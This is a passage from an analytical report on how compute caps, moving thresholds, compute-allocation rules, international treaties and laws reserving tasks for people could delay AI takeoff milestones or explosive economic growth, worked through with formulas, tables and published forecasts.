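Automation can also make a limit more effective than the rule implies. If AI speeds up research, a cap that delays the next AI model also delays that model's help in building its successor, and the lost time accumulates. Which effect is larger depends on whether research is limited more by ideas or by experiments. If labour supplies two thirds of the input, many automated researchers could largely make up for a lack of chips. *How slower does takeoff go with 10x less compute*, which uses a modified AI Futures Model, concludes instead that during takeoff, experimental compute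 limits progress so tightly that extra researchers add little. That conclusion relies on an estimate from a poll of AI researchers, and no experiment has yet settled the question.

### How long a fixed cap lasts

A law might also set a compute cap, a fixed maximum for any training run. Companies could then raise effective compute only by improving their algorithms. If a milestone needs $M$ times the effective compute that the cap allows at first, and algorithms improve by a factor $a$ each year, the cap holds for

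$$T = \frac{\log M}{\log a}$$

years. Take $M$ as 10,000, the span of takeoff that Davidson guessed in his report for Open Philanthropy. At a sixfold yearly improvement the cap holds for about 5 years, and at threefold for about 8. Whitfill and colleagues' own data imply a rate of 3.5-fold, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Years until the milestone |
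|---|---|
| 1.9× (low end of the interval) | 14 |
| 3× | 8 |
| 3.5× | 7 |
| 6× | 5 |
| 37× (high end of the interval) | 2.5 |

The calculation assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate under the cap. This is plausible if the law limits only individual training runs, because companies can still expand their experiments. It would be wrong under a cap on all research compute, which would hold $E$ fixed. In the second equation at the start of this section, the rate of improvement would then fall as ideas get harder to find. Starting from threefold a year, a 10,000-fold improvement would take about 14 years if $\beta$ were 0.1 and about 45 years if it were 0.3. Those figures leave out any help from AI systems that do research, so they are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast. Even so, the delay can depend more on which compute the law caps than on the level of the cap.

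### Why thresholds wear out

The cap also becomes less useful during those years, because better algorithms let companies build a more capable model with the same number of operations. If algorithms improved threefold a year, legislators would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year to hold capability still. A limit of 10²⁶ operations would fall below 4 × 10²⁴ after three years, or below 5 × 10²³ if algorithms improved sixfold a year. Inspectors would find the lower limits harder to enforce. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that training runs above 10²⁶ operations are much easier to monitor than runs above 10²⁰.

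Governments have already written numbers like these into rules. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on the makers of general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Late in its term, the Biden administration set the threshold for "controlled models" in its AI Diffusion Framework at 10²⁶ operations. At the time, only about two public models exceeded that figure. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 45 and 148 will do so by the end of 2028, and that between 103 and 306 will exceed the EU's threshold.

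A rule that applied only above 10²⁶ operations would have missed some of the models it was meant to catch. Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer operations than that. A reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that the disclosure covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's strongest may well have exceeded that threshold. Kaplan also said that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high, so forecasts that rely on such estimates, like Kumar and Manning's, may also be too high.

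A threshold can instead move with the frontier. Kumar and Manning found that a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the computing power of the largest training run would catch a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. That keeps the regulator's workload manageable, but it doesn't restrain anyone, since the threshold rises whenever the leading company trains a bigger model. Limits on measured ability avoid both problems if the measure is good. One candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan thinks it is useful for forecasting, but it doesn't measure what the model later learns through reinforcement learning, which companies use to teach it to write code and solve scientific problems.

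### Simulated limits on AI research

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project simulated two of its proposed rules: the minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, and the nine-month limit on AI used in research. Both rules act on a company's research rather than individual training runs.

In the simulation, once companies reach the Automated Coder milestone, they must use at least 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for safety research. The remaining 5% goes to improving AI models. The forecasters assumed that the published safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% would, so capabilities research gets the equivalent of 10% of a company's compute. They ran the AI Futures Model with Kokotajlo's median parameters and again with Lifland's.

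The forecasters published the trajectories as charts, without stating the length of the delay in the text. They say a constant percentage limit on computing power adds most of the delay at fairly low levels of capability, early in the takeoff. They consider this a defect because they think the risk is greatest later, when more capable AI could also help with safety research.

*How slower does takeoff go with 10x less compute* gives the nearest published estimate. Cutting research compute to a tenth makes takeoff about six times slower in the median simulation, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. If the cut comes two years before the Automated Coder, the median is about five times slower. Both comparisons freeze compute after the cut, and the baseline is a company whose compute is frozen but not cut.

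The analysis had to change how the model counts effective compute. The original version, like Davidson's model and GATE, multiplies all the training compute a company has ever used by today's software efficiency. This works when everything grows smoothly, but not when compute is suddenly cut. Cutting the accumulated total tenfold would instantly make the company's best AI much weaker in the model, even though the company still has that AI. If the total is left alone, the cut seems to do little, because each new algorithm also improves training runs from years earlier without any new compute. The revised version applies each improvement only to the compute that companies use after discovering it.

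After a tenfold cut, progress in the revised model drops to a tenth of its former speed and then partly recovers as software improves. For a cut by a factor $k$, takeoff eventually becomes slower by a factor of

$$N = k^{(\eta+\beta)/(1+\beta)}$$

where $\eta$ is the percentage by which research effort rises with 1% more experimental compute. If ideas get harder to find very quickly, $\beta$ is large and $N$ approaches $k$, so a tenfold cut means a tenfold slowdown. If they stay equally easy to find, $\beta$ is zero and only the direct loss of experiments matters.

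The formula can be roughly applied to the August proposal. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example in which an unrestricted company spends 66% of its compute on capabilities research. Going from 66% to the equivalent of 10% is a 6.6-fold cut. If the formula's exponent is set so that a tenfold cut causes a sixfold slowdown, takeoff would be about 4.3 times slower. The AI Futures Project uses 1.5 years as an example of the time from Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI at full speed, which the formula would lengthen to about six and a half years. The published 80% interval corresponds to roughly four to eight years. These figures are extrapolated from a different simulation, so they indicate the scale of the effect but cannot replace the missing results.

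Compared with the minimum shares, the nine-month rule allows faster progress at low levels of capability and slower progress at high ones. If AI's contribution to coding doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo assumes, nine months is 1.8 doublings, so the permitted AI contributes about 29% as much as the newest one. At the level he estimated for August 2026, engineers would work 1.3 times as fast as without AI instead of twice as fast. At his threshold for the Automated Coder, they would work 6.5 times as fast instead of 20. The rule slows progress only a little while AI contributes little, and slows it most if AI begins to improve very quickly. People who doubt that AI will ever speed up research much would therefore have less reason to oppose the rule.

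The starting date also matters for the minimum shares. If they begin before the Automated Coder arrives, they delay that milestone but add less time to the takeoff after it. Most of the forecasters' proposals could start quickly, and the simplest version, a 100% minimum for outside customers, is effectively a pause on training. Companies might still build up training data before the pause, and people could find ways to run existing models more efficiently during it.

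Imperfect enforcement would shorten these delays by an unknown amount. A company could pay an outside firm to generate training data and count the work as customer service. Dean and Larsen argue that thorough auditing could limit errors to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, it is more than the 5% that the August proposal openly allows for improving models. Adding it to the 10% used above would cut the slowdown from a factor of 4.3 to about 3. The error has less effect under a looser limit. Dean and Larsen's example reduces capabilities research to 20% of compute, which by the same formula slows takeoff by a factor of about 2.5, or 2.1 with the auditing error. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already gives a breakdown of the company's compute, and regulators would need similar figures from every company.

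### AI 2040: Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes a much longer delay. In its scenario, the US and Chinese governments agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The forecasters recommend this scenario rather than predict it, though they think it plausible enough to aim for. The ten-year delay is therefore a goal, not an estimate of a treaty's expected effect.

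Under the plan, companies in several countries would continue to develop AI slowly and would publish everything except the trained models. Kokotajlo told Axios in *First look* that outside groups could then check the companies' safety claims. He also acknowledged that the intended audience would probably not listen. Published algorithms would also be available to anyone who secretly breaks the agreement, but the plan relies on controlling chips, not algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives an estimate that governments could track 98.5% of existing AI chips. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo estimated that about 99% of AI compute is in data centres that countries could declare to each other.

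Kaplan's disclosure makes the remaining 1 or 2% more important. If companies can train frontier models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, backslashN argued, unmonitored compute could become dangerous soon, or may be dangerous already. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of 2023, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 8,000 of them would reach 10²⁶ in a year, which is a small number for a government to hide. But secretly training a copy of a 2026 model is a long way from reaching superintelligence first. If the hidden share is 1.5% of today's chips and never grows, and algorithms improve threefold a year, the hidden chips would take nearly four years to match the effective compute of all today's chips. A treaty that slowed algorithmic progress would lengthen this. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges internal disagreement about covert projects during writing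 and substantial remaining uncertainty.

The plan's timing has also become tighter. Its 2030 date for superintelligence without a deal was set before the November forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Under the newer forecasts, governments would have to negotiate and verify the agreement in about a year for it to begin at the same point in AI's development. Otherwise, it would begin with much more capable systems already in use.

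### Leakage

A restriction in one country leaves developers elsewhere free to continue. The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies are about four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones and that China would take about a year to catch up if the US halted. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because much of China's progress comes from training models on the outputs of American ones and adopting algorithms that Americans discovered. These estimates imply that without new American models China would advance at between a third and two thirds of its present speed.

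A US cap might hold American companies back for five to eight years, but it would delay the milestone's first arrival anywhere in the world by much less. The AI Futures Project believes the US could gain at most a year or so by acting alone, whereas an international agreement could gain years and potentially decades. The six-and-a-half-year takeoff calculated above would therefore require China to adopt a similar cap, or the US to give up its lead.

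The forecasters still favour the US acting alone. They think China might follow the example because it also wants to avoid disaster. If it didn't, the US could speed up again before losing its lead, having gained some time and some experience in regulating AI. They also argue that American companies cannot at present keep a determined government out of their systems, so if a US company raced ahead, China might steal its best model. Slowing down while improving security could leave the US with a larger lead when it matters.

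That last argument depends on security improving quickly during the pause, and the AI Futures Project doesn't estimate how quickly it would. The plan to speed up again also makes the delay harder to forecast. If everyone expects the US to abandon its restrictions once China comes close, how long they last depends on Chinese progress, so it would be wrong to model them as lasting a fixed number of years.

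Companies might also move abroad. AI Impacts notes that very strict US rules could push leading companies to try to leave, or make them irrelevant if they stayed, unless the rules applied worldwide.

### Overhang

When a restriction ends, companies may have far more computing power than they were allowed to use. They could then catch up quickly, in which case the arrival date would be the same as without the restriction, but the final stage would be more abrupt.

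AI Impacts contrasts two extreme models of what happens when a restriction ends. Companies either jump to where they would have been without it or resume at the old rate from where they stopped. In the earlier example, the milestone is four orders of magnitude away, with software adding 0.48 a year and physical compute 0.71, so it takes 3.4 years to reach without restraint. If the size of training runs is frozen for three years while software improves as before, the delay depends on which model holds. If chips and money keep accumulating and companies can use them all at once, training compute jumps 140-fold when the freeze ends, and the milestone arrives on its original date. If companies resume at the old rate, it arrives after 5.2 years. The three-year freeze therefore causes a delay of between zero and 21 months.

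AI Impacts expects the truth to lie somewhere between the extremes. It doesn't know where, but it gives good reasons to doubt full catch-up. Companies learn from each training run how to do the next larger one, and a 140-fold jump would skip several of those lessons. Better AI also brings in revenue, attracts investors and speeds up research. A restriction interrupts all of these, so by the time it ended, companies would probably have bought fewer chips than if the old trend had continued.

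Overhang is also a problem only if the restriction ends suddenly, as it might if a court struck it down or a government panicked about a rival. AI Impacts suggests a ceiling that rises gradually, so that there is less unused capacity to release at any one time. The August proposal for allocating compute lacks this protection. Soon after repeal, a company could switch chips from serving customers back to research, raising capabilities research from the equivalent of 10% of compute to 66%.

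When one input to AI progress is limited, others can keep growing. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* finds that, if powerful AI is close, pausing improvements in software efficiency can greatly increase the maximum speed of takeoff. Investment continues and hardware improves during the pause, so the takeoff begins with enough chips to run many more AI researchers.

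The AI Futures Project treats this as a problem mainly for international agreements, since these could last long enough for large amounts of compute, which it calls "dry tinder", to accumulate outside capabilities research. *AI 2040* proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", an arrangement designed to ensure that the large data centres would be destroyed if the deal collapsed. If it worked, both countries would resume the race with fewer chips than they had before the collapse, and the delay would continue until they had rebuilt.

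## Restraint as a probability and a length of delay

A forecaster can also adjust a finished forecast for restraint by multiplying it by a probability, adding a number of years, or treating restraint and the milestone as two events, either of which could happen first. The same guess about politics can change the forecast by very different amounts depending on the method.

### One factor among ten

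Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, multiplied ten probabilities together. Their milestone, transformative AGI, is AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and that is already in use at scale. Each probability assumes that the conditions before it hold:

$$\underbrace{0.60\times0.40\times0.16\times0.60\times0.46}_{\text{technology}}\times\underbrace{0.70}_{\text{regulation}}\times\underbrace{0.90\times0.70\times0.90\times0.95}_{\text{other delays}}\approx 0.004$$

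The technical conditions are suitable algorithms, a way for AI to learn faster than people, running costs below $25 an hour, cheap robots, and mass production of chips and power. The last four factors are the chances of avoiding delays caused by early AGI systems, war, pandemics and economic depression.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance that regulation does not push transformative AGI past 2043 at 70%, which they acknowledge is a guess. They expected that falling AI costs would threaten people's jobs and that governments would worry about national security. They also listed technologies societies had invented and then held back, including biological weapons and, for a few years in the US, genetic tests sold directly to consumers. But they thought that, because of AI's benefits, people would most likely not stall it.

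Taking regulation out of the product raises it only from 0.4% to about 0.6%. The five technical factors alone multiply to 1.1%, which leaves regulation little probability to remove, so the small change doesn't show that restraint is unimportant. If the technical chance were 90%, the same regulation factor would cut it to 63%. In their estimate for 2100, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raise the chance of avoiding derailment by regulation to 90% and get a total of 41%, which would be 45% without that factor. Regulation therefore removes about four percentage points in the 2100 estimate, compared with about 0.2 in the 2043 estimate, even though derailment is considered less likely.

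The chance of avoiding regulation rises from 70% to 90% because of the deadline. If AGI would otherwise arrive in 2041, a three-year pause would delay it past 2043 but would not affect a forecast for 2100. The 30% chance of regulation therefore combines the chance of restraint with the chance that it lasts long enough to matter, and reusing it for another date requires separating the two. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advise readers who expect AGI within five or ten years to lower their estimates of the chances of derailment substantially. A 30% chance spread evenly over the 20 years to 2043 is about 1.8% a year, or 8.5% over five years.

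### Do the factors overlap?

One reader objected that extensive regulation would slow algorithms and hardware as well. If the algorithms, chips and robots have all arrived by 2043, there has therefore probably been little regulation, so the chance of avoiding extensive regulation, given the earlier steps, should be well above 70%. The reader also objected that if the technical steps have only a 1% chance of success by 2043, most of that chance falls just before the deadline, when little time remains for anything to go wrong.

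In reply, one of the two forecasters said that the first five factors describe a world without derailments, and the other five give the chance that a world otherwise on track stays on track. On this reading, the product doesn't count regulation twice, because one factor covers all of regulation's effects, including any on algorithms. But the first five estimates then have to leave out those effects, and the argument for the 30% becomes harder to follow. That argument describes a public alarmed by computers that can already think and talk, and by then governments could slow only the remaining technical work. Even so, after this exchange the reader no longer necessarily disagreed with the 70%.

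A bigger problem is that politics can only slow AI in this product. The reader proposed adding events that could bring a late project forward, such as an international race to build AGI, and gave three of them a 5% chance each, which raised the total from 0.4% to about 14%. The forecaster agreed that including such events was reasonable and would give much higher numbers. Adding the race alone, at 5%, raises the total to just over 5%, while removing regulation from the product adds less than 0.2 percentage points. The fear of AI that leads one government to restrict it could lead another to hurry, so a forecast that includes only the first reaction will, on average, predict AGI too late.

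Trevor Klee relied far more on restraint in an entry for a forecasting contest run by the FTX Future Fund. He argued that the fund should cut its probability of AGI to 2%. He expected AI of intermediate ability to cause a highly publicised accident or take part in a frightening military action, and the backlash to delay AGI by at least a few decades. This requires great confidence about politics, because a forecaster who cuts a technical estimate of 20% to 2% through restraint alone must be 90% sure that the restraint will begin in time and last past the deadline.

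### Barnett's estimates of the delay

Representing restraint as years added to a forecast avoids the dependence on a deadline. Matthew Barnett, who objected to forecasts that omit restraint, changed his own estimate of the delay considerably between 2021 and 2023.

In 2021 he gave regulation as one of three reasons to expect AI later than most forecasters did. The other two were the decades that technologies usually take to spread and a tendency to overestimate how general AI systems are. He was inclined to rank regulation as the least important of the three, but thought it the most uncertain. Given all three, he found it hard to see transformative AI arriving within 50 years.

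Readers accepted the direction of this argument more readily than its figure of 50 years. One pointed out that the argument gave no specific reason for 50 years, since the same reasoning would apply to smartphones or reusable rockets. Another agreed about regulation and slow adoption, and had added about five years to the biological anchors date mainly for those two reasons.

Readers also disagreed about whether restraint could last. One thought that any country that restricted AI would fall so far behind its competitors that it would have to give up the restrictions. Another replied that by the same logic no country could overregulate anything, yet countries do. The losses fall on the regulated firms, and regulators don't respond to them as the firms do. A third expected most AGI development to consist of writing and testing code inside research departments. Politicians notice the algorithms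 that companies use on the public but rarely the ones companies are still testing, so the will to regulate research might come only after something had escaped from a laboratory.

At that stage Barnett imagined a delay of about 20 years. In December 2022 he reduced this to between 3 and 10 years. He still thought that other forecasters underrated regulation, but he had become less confident about how long the delays would last. He did not derive either figure from data. He expected some restraint because he thought AI, unlike nuclear weapons, would do visible harm well before it was fully developed. He also expected people to distrust AI in important jobs until it had a long record of success. He noted that regulators remained sceptical of Tesla's driving software even though it seemed to do the right thing in perhaps more than 99% of situations.

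His milestone was the first year in which the world economy grows by more than 30%, or an event of similar significance. His median was 2037 without delays and 2047 with them. Regulation explains only part of this ten-year gap, which also includes unrelated catastrophes and a 15% chance that he was fundamentally wrong about AI. Even if a delay of 3 to 10 years were certain, the median would be between 2040 and 2047. In May 2023 he thought the milestone would probably come within 15 years if nothing held it back, and his median allowing for delays was about 2045.

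One reader expected regulation to delay this economic milestone substantially but to have little effect on when AI becomes dangerous, because governments would find it much harder to slow AI development than to stop AI from taking jobs. Barnett agreed that AI could be dangerous well before it produced 30% growth. His delay of 3 to 10 years is therefore probably too long to use in forecasting the Automated Coder or any other milestone inside an AI company.

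### Mixing two forecasts

Barnett combined his delays by judgment. The calculation can also be explicit. Let $F(t)$ be the probability, in the technical forecast, that the milestone arrives by date $t$. If restraint has probability $p$ and always lasts $d$ years, then

$$P(T\le t)=(1-p)\,F(t)+p\,F(t-d)$$

The first term is the case without restraint. The second is the case with it, where everything happens $d$ years later.

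The mean arrival date moves by $p \times d$. With a 30% chance of a ten-year delay, that is three years. The median behaves differently. If the technical forecast is narrow, almost none of the delayed cases have happened by the new median, so $F(t-d)$ is close to zero and

$$0.7\,F(t)\approx 0.5,\qquad F(t)\approx 0.71$$

The new median is therefore about the 71st percentile of the original forecast. How many years away that is depends on the forecaster's technical uncertainty. For a bell-shaped forecast, the results are:

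| Standard deviation of the technical forecast | Mean moves by | Median moves by | 90th percentile moves by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 years | 7 months | 9.1 years |
| 5 years | 3 years | 2.4 years | 6.0 years |
| 10 years | 3 years | 2.9 years | 4.4 years |

A forecaster who is nearly sure of the technical date can thus give restraint a substantial probability and still publish almost the same median, so forecasts that report only a median leave out most of the effect. On a lognormal curve fitted to the percentiles that Kokotajlo published in August 2026, the same 30% chance of a ten-year delay moves his median for the Automated Coder by only nine months, to the original 71st percentile at around August 2028. The date by which he would be 90% confident moves from April 2030 to about mid-2038.

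The first term also gives a quick check on any forecast that allows for restraint, because the total can't be smaller than that term. In May 2023 Barnett at first gave a 2% chance of transformative AI before 2030. A reader pointed out that an aggressive version of Davidson's model gave 28% for full automation. Delays would have to be about 93% likely to explain the whole gap, but the reader saw at least a 20% chance of no significant delay, which implies a total of at least 5.6% (20% of 28%). Barnett replied that he also doubted robots would improve so quickly, but he agreed that he should have said something like 3–6%.

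A single value of $d$ delays every point on the curve by the same amount, which is a fair description of the effect of a one-off rise in the cost of computing. Epoch AI's figures imply that effective compute grows by 1.19 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, a worldwide tax that doubled the price of AI chips would cause a delay of about three months. In the discussion of Barnett's 2022 update, one participant gave a greater than 10% chance to "draconian" controls that would leave the largest developers with less than 1% of the effective compute they would otherwise have. A constant hundredfold gap equals only 20 months of growth at the same rate. No single $d$ can describe a control that keeps tightening, because it delays distant milestones more than near ones.

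Restraint might also end when some condition is met, whatever the date. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would postpone superintelligence until adequate safety measures exist, potentially for decades. The proposal does not forecast what governments will do, but it shows why using a single typical delay can mislead. Suppose there is a 25% chance of a three-year pause and a 5% chance of a 50-year one. Together they push back the mean date of the milestone by 3.25 years, of which 2.5 come from the 50-year pause. If the longer pause never ended, the mean would be infinite and the probability of reaching the milestone would never rise above 95%, but the median would not change.

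### A race between restraint and the milestone

Restraint can delay a milestone only if it begins before the milestone is reached. In the mixture formula, this condition is implicit in $p$, which the forecaster chooses separately from the technical dates. A forecaster who moves a milestone's predicted date from 2045 to 2028 and keeps the same $p$ is assuming that governments will act much sooner than they would have on the slower path.

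Hazard rates make this assumption visible. Let $h$ be the rate at which restraint begins and $m$ the rate at which the milestone arrives, both constant and independent of each other. The probability that neither has happened by time $t$ is $e^{-(h+m)t}$. Restraint then begins in the next instant with probability $h\,dt$. Adding this up over all times gives

$$P(\text{restraint first})=\int_0^\infty h\,e^{-(h+m)t}\,dt=\frac{h}{h+m}$$

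If restraint and the milestone each have a yearly hazard of 5%, the average wait for the milestone is 20 years without restraint, and restraint comes first half the time. If the milestone's hazard is instead 25%, its average wait is four years, and restraint comes first one time in six. If restraint causes a ten-year delay whenever it comes first, the mean arrival date is later by five years in the slow case and by 20 months in the fast one.

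For a given hazard rate, restraint is less likely to come before the milestone when timelines are short. If the milestone is about a year away on average, its hazard rate is about 100% a year, and restraint has an even chance of coming first only if its own rate is as high.

The comparison assumes that restraint depends on calendar time. If it depends on AI's capabilities instead, progress that is five times as fast raises both hazards from 5% to 25%, and restraint still comes first half the time. Alarm over accidents and layoffs probably does depend on capabilities. But legislatures and treaty negotiators don't automatically work faster when AI progresses faster, so the step from alarm to binding rules depends mostly on calendar time.

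A fixed waiting time can represent that step. If binding restraint begins $L$ years after the event that sets it off, the chance that it still comes before the milestone is

$$\frac{h}{h+m}\,e^{-mL}$$

where $h$ is now the hazard of the triggering event. The exponential is the chance that the milestone holds off for another $L$ years.

### How long a treaty would take

Guest (2023), in *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries*, estimated this waiting time for a US-Chinese agreement to regulate the training of dangerous AI models. The wait starts at what he calls a "risk awareness moment", after which the relevant people are so concerned about extreme risks from AI that extreme measures become possible, though not inevitable. This moment need not follow a single dramatic event. The relevant people could be a country's policymakers, its public or the staff of AI companies, and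 some groups might not reach that point before it is too late.

Guest first estimated whether negotiations would happen at all. He assumed that policymakers and the public in both countries had reached this level of concern and that people worried about AI risk were campaigning hard for the agreement. He gave a 60% chance that the US and its allies would seek such a deal, despite distrust of China and the burden of inspections. If they did, he gave a 70% chance that serious negotiations with China would follow. Multiplying the two gives about 40%. Both numbers come from his own reasoning because he found no good historical data on how often countries take up proposed agreements.

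For the length of negotiations he did have data. He took five groups of past agreements and weighted them by how relevant he thought they were:

| Past agreements | Weight | Average negotiating time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet and US-Russian limits on strategic nuclear arms | 10% | 3.4 |
| First agreements covering key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 |
| Nuclear inspection agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 |
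| All multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 |
| Multilateral security agreements proposed by a great power | 30% | 3.2 |

The weighted average is 4.5 years. Guest shortened it to four, with a 90% interval of two to eight, mainly because he expected frightened governments to hurry. His estimate covers the time from the risk awareness moment to signature, though he thought formal talks would begin within months of that moment. He also gave a 70% chance that countries would be following the agreement, at least informally, within six months of signing.

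The table includes only agreements that countries eventually signed. Guest allows for this by applying the four years only to cases in which negotiations would succeed if they had enough time. The average also depends heavily on the inspection agreements, which contribute 1.9 of the 4.5 years. Without them, it falls to 3.3 years. But an AI agreement would need intrusive inspections too, so there is a case for giving them more weight, which would make four years too short.

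Adding Guest's four years to the race greatly reduces the chance that a treaty comes in time. The middle column below assumes that the risk awareness moment has a 5% yearly hazard, and the last column assumes that it has just happened. Both assume that negotiations always succeed, which favors the treaty.

| Average wait for the milestone | Treaty in time, awareness still to come | Treaty in time, awareness just reached |
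|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 41% | 82% |
| 4 years | 6% | 37% |
| 1 year | 0.1% | 2% |

The last row roughly corresponds to the AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecasts for a Superhuman AI Researcher. On Guest's central estimate, a treaty signed by the end of 2027 would have required a risk awareness moment by the end of 2023. His fastest plausible case, two years, would have required one by the end of 2025. National laws and agreements between a few companies need fewer parties to agree and could come sooner, so these numbers shouldn't be used as estimates for restraint in general.

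### Forecasts of awareness and agreement

A 2023 follow-up forecast estimated the dates that Guest had left open. It gave a 44% chance that US policymakers were already having a risk awareness moment and a 57% chance that Chinese policymakers were. If neither country had reached that point, it gave a 60% chance of this happening by 2026. The forecaster concluded that there was at least a 40% chance of having enough time for an agreement, but relied on a review of published forecasts whose median date for transformative AI was 2045. Earlier dates would sharply lower that chance.

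The 44% was probably too high, judging by what followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *When have warning shots led to international…*, from the newsletter The Option Space, describes how the release opened a "policy window". Thousands of researchers signed open letters, legislators amended the EU's AI Act, and several countries set up AI safety institutes. But the UK's summit at Bletchley Park produced only non-binding declarations, and no binding international agreement followed. This suggests that a burst of public attention can pass without starting the four-year clock. It doesn't prove that no risk awareness moment occurred, because Guest's definition requires only that extreme measures become possible.

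*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reads the same events more hopefully. In its model, a moratorium serves a country's own interest once the expected harm from losing control of AI is large enough compared with the other losses and gains. It cites expert warnings, the 28 signatures on the Bletchley declaration and the network of safety institutes that followed as evidence that governments' estimate of this harm is rising. It concludes that the conditions for a moratorium may be closer than people commonly assume, but it gives no probability. If the estimate is rising, forecasters have a reason to let $h$ increase over time, but they still need another basis for its starting value. Governments also sacrifice much less by joining a network of institutes than by giving up a lead in AI, so those that joined may be far from willing to give up a lead.

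These forecasts come from individuals, and most of the numbers are judgments made in 2022 or 2023. They also answer different questions, so combining them takes care. The follow-up forecaster gave a 75% chance that an agreement of Guest's type, if a treaty body could enforce it, would significantly delay transformative AI. Multiplying this by Guest's 40% chance of serious negotiations gives 30%, the value of $p$ in the mixture example. That figure applies only once both countries have become alarmed, and it assumes the talks have time to finish. If the milestone is four years away on average, a treaty that takes four years has a 37% chance of arriving before it, which lowers the 30% to 11%.

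## Restraint in models of AI-driven economic growth

Laws can hold back AI's economic effects without delaying its capabilities. Economists who study these effects usually assume capable AI and model how fast output would then grow. Much of the debate concerns "explosive growth", defined as growth in world output of more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. Restraint enters these models either as a limit on which tasks AI may do or as a pace that society chooses.

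### Why replacing labour speeds up growth

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, written two years before his takeoff model, Davidson (2021) starts from economic history. For most of the past 10,000 years, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output again. Annual world economic growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to reach 3%. This feedback loop ended around 1880, because families in rich countries began having fewer children as they got richer. AI that can replace workers would restore the loop, since a society can use extra output to create more AI workers, much as it once used extra food to support more people.

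Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, quantify the loop. If machines and AI do all the work, output is proportional to $AK^{b}$, where $A$ is the level of technology, $K$ is the stock of machines and computers, and $b$ is the percentage gain in output from 1% more of them. Investment raises both $A$ and $K$. Ideas get harder to find, and estimates for the US economy imply that 1% more research input eventually raises $A$ by only about 0.32%. Growth still accelerates if $b$ is above 0.68. Copying every factory and its AI workers would double output, which makes $b$ equal to 1.

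They also show that fast growth doesn't require better technology. If an AI worker costs about $15,000 to build, investing a fifth of output in AI workers and other capital is enough for 30% growth. The $15,000 comes from a rough estimate of how much computation a human brain performs. If the brain performs ten times as much, explosive growth looks unlikely at the hardware prices they used. All these calculations assume that people let AI do the work.

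### Tasks that the law keeps for people

Suppose instead that the law reserves some tasks for people. Erdil and Besiroglu's task model wasn't designed for this, but it fits. Output depends on a large number of tasks, and $I_i$ is the input of work on task $i$:

$$Y = A\left(\int_0^1 I_i^{\rho}\,di\right)^{1/\rho}$$

The parameter $\rho$ describes how well more of one task makes up for less of another. At $\rho=1$, tasks are perfect substitutes. When $\rho$ is negative, tasks complement each other, as surgery and anaesthesia do, and a shortage of one reduces the value of the rest. As $\rho$ falls further below zero, total output comes closer to depending only on the scarcest task.

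Before automation, the best plan is to spread the available work $I$ evenly, which gives $Y=AI$. Now let AI supply unlimited input on every task except a share $f$. With $\rho$ below zero, the abundant tasks drop out of the formula, because making them still more abundant adds nothing. All the people move to the reserved tasks, so each of those gets $I/f$, and

$$Y = A\left(f\left(\frac{I}{f}\right)^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho} = AI\,f^{(1-\rho)/\rho}$$

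Output therefore rises by a factor of $f^{(1-\rho)/\rho}$. At $\rho=-1$ this is simply $1/f^2$.

| Share of tasks reserved | Rise in output, ρ = −0.5 | ρ = −1 | ρ = −2 | Years of 30% growth this allows, ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000-fold | 100-fold | 32-fold | 18 |
| 25% | 64-fold | 16-fold | 8-fold | 11 |
| 50% | 8-fold | 4-fold | 2.8-fold | 5 |

In Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, the upper limit on the boost from automation corresponds to $\rho=-0.5$. Erdil and Besiroglu consider values from −1.2 to −0.14 plausible, but their range comes from estimates of how easily capital replaces labour in the US, which isn't quite the same as how easily one task replaces another.

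The last column matters for forecasts of explosive growth, since a fourfold rise produces 30% annual growth only if it happens within about five years. The more slowly AI spreads, the fewer tasks a law would have to reserve to keep average growth below that rate. At $\rho=-1$, the law would have to reserve about 27% of tasks if AI spread over a decade, but only 7% if it took 20 years.

Growth is also fastest late in the process. If AI takes over one percentage point of all tasks each year, the formula with $\rho=-1$ gives annual growth of about 2% at the start, 4% when half the tasks remain and 20% when a tenth remain. A law that reserves the last tenth for humans would hardly affect economic statistics for decades, but would then prevent the fastest growth.

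Unlimited input is a strong assumption, particularly when the reserved share is small. With $\rho=-1$ and a tenth of tasks reserved, giving each automated task ten times its old input raises output tenfold, instead of the 100-fold rise that unlimited input would give. With half the tasks reserved, the same tenfold input raises output 3.3-fold, close to the fourfold maximum. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the US labour force, so the larger figures would require enormous numbers of new chips.

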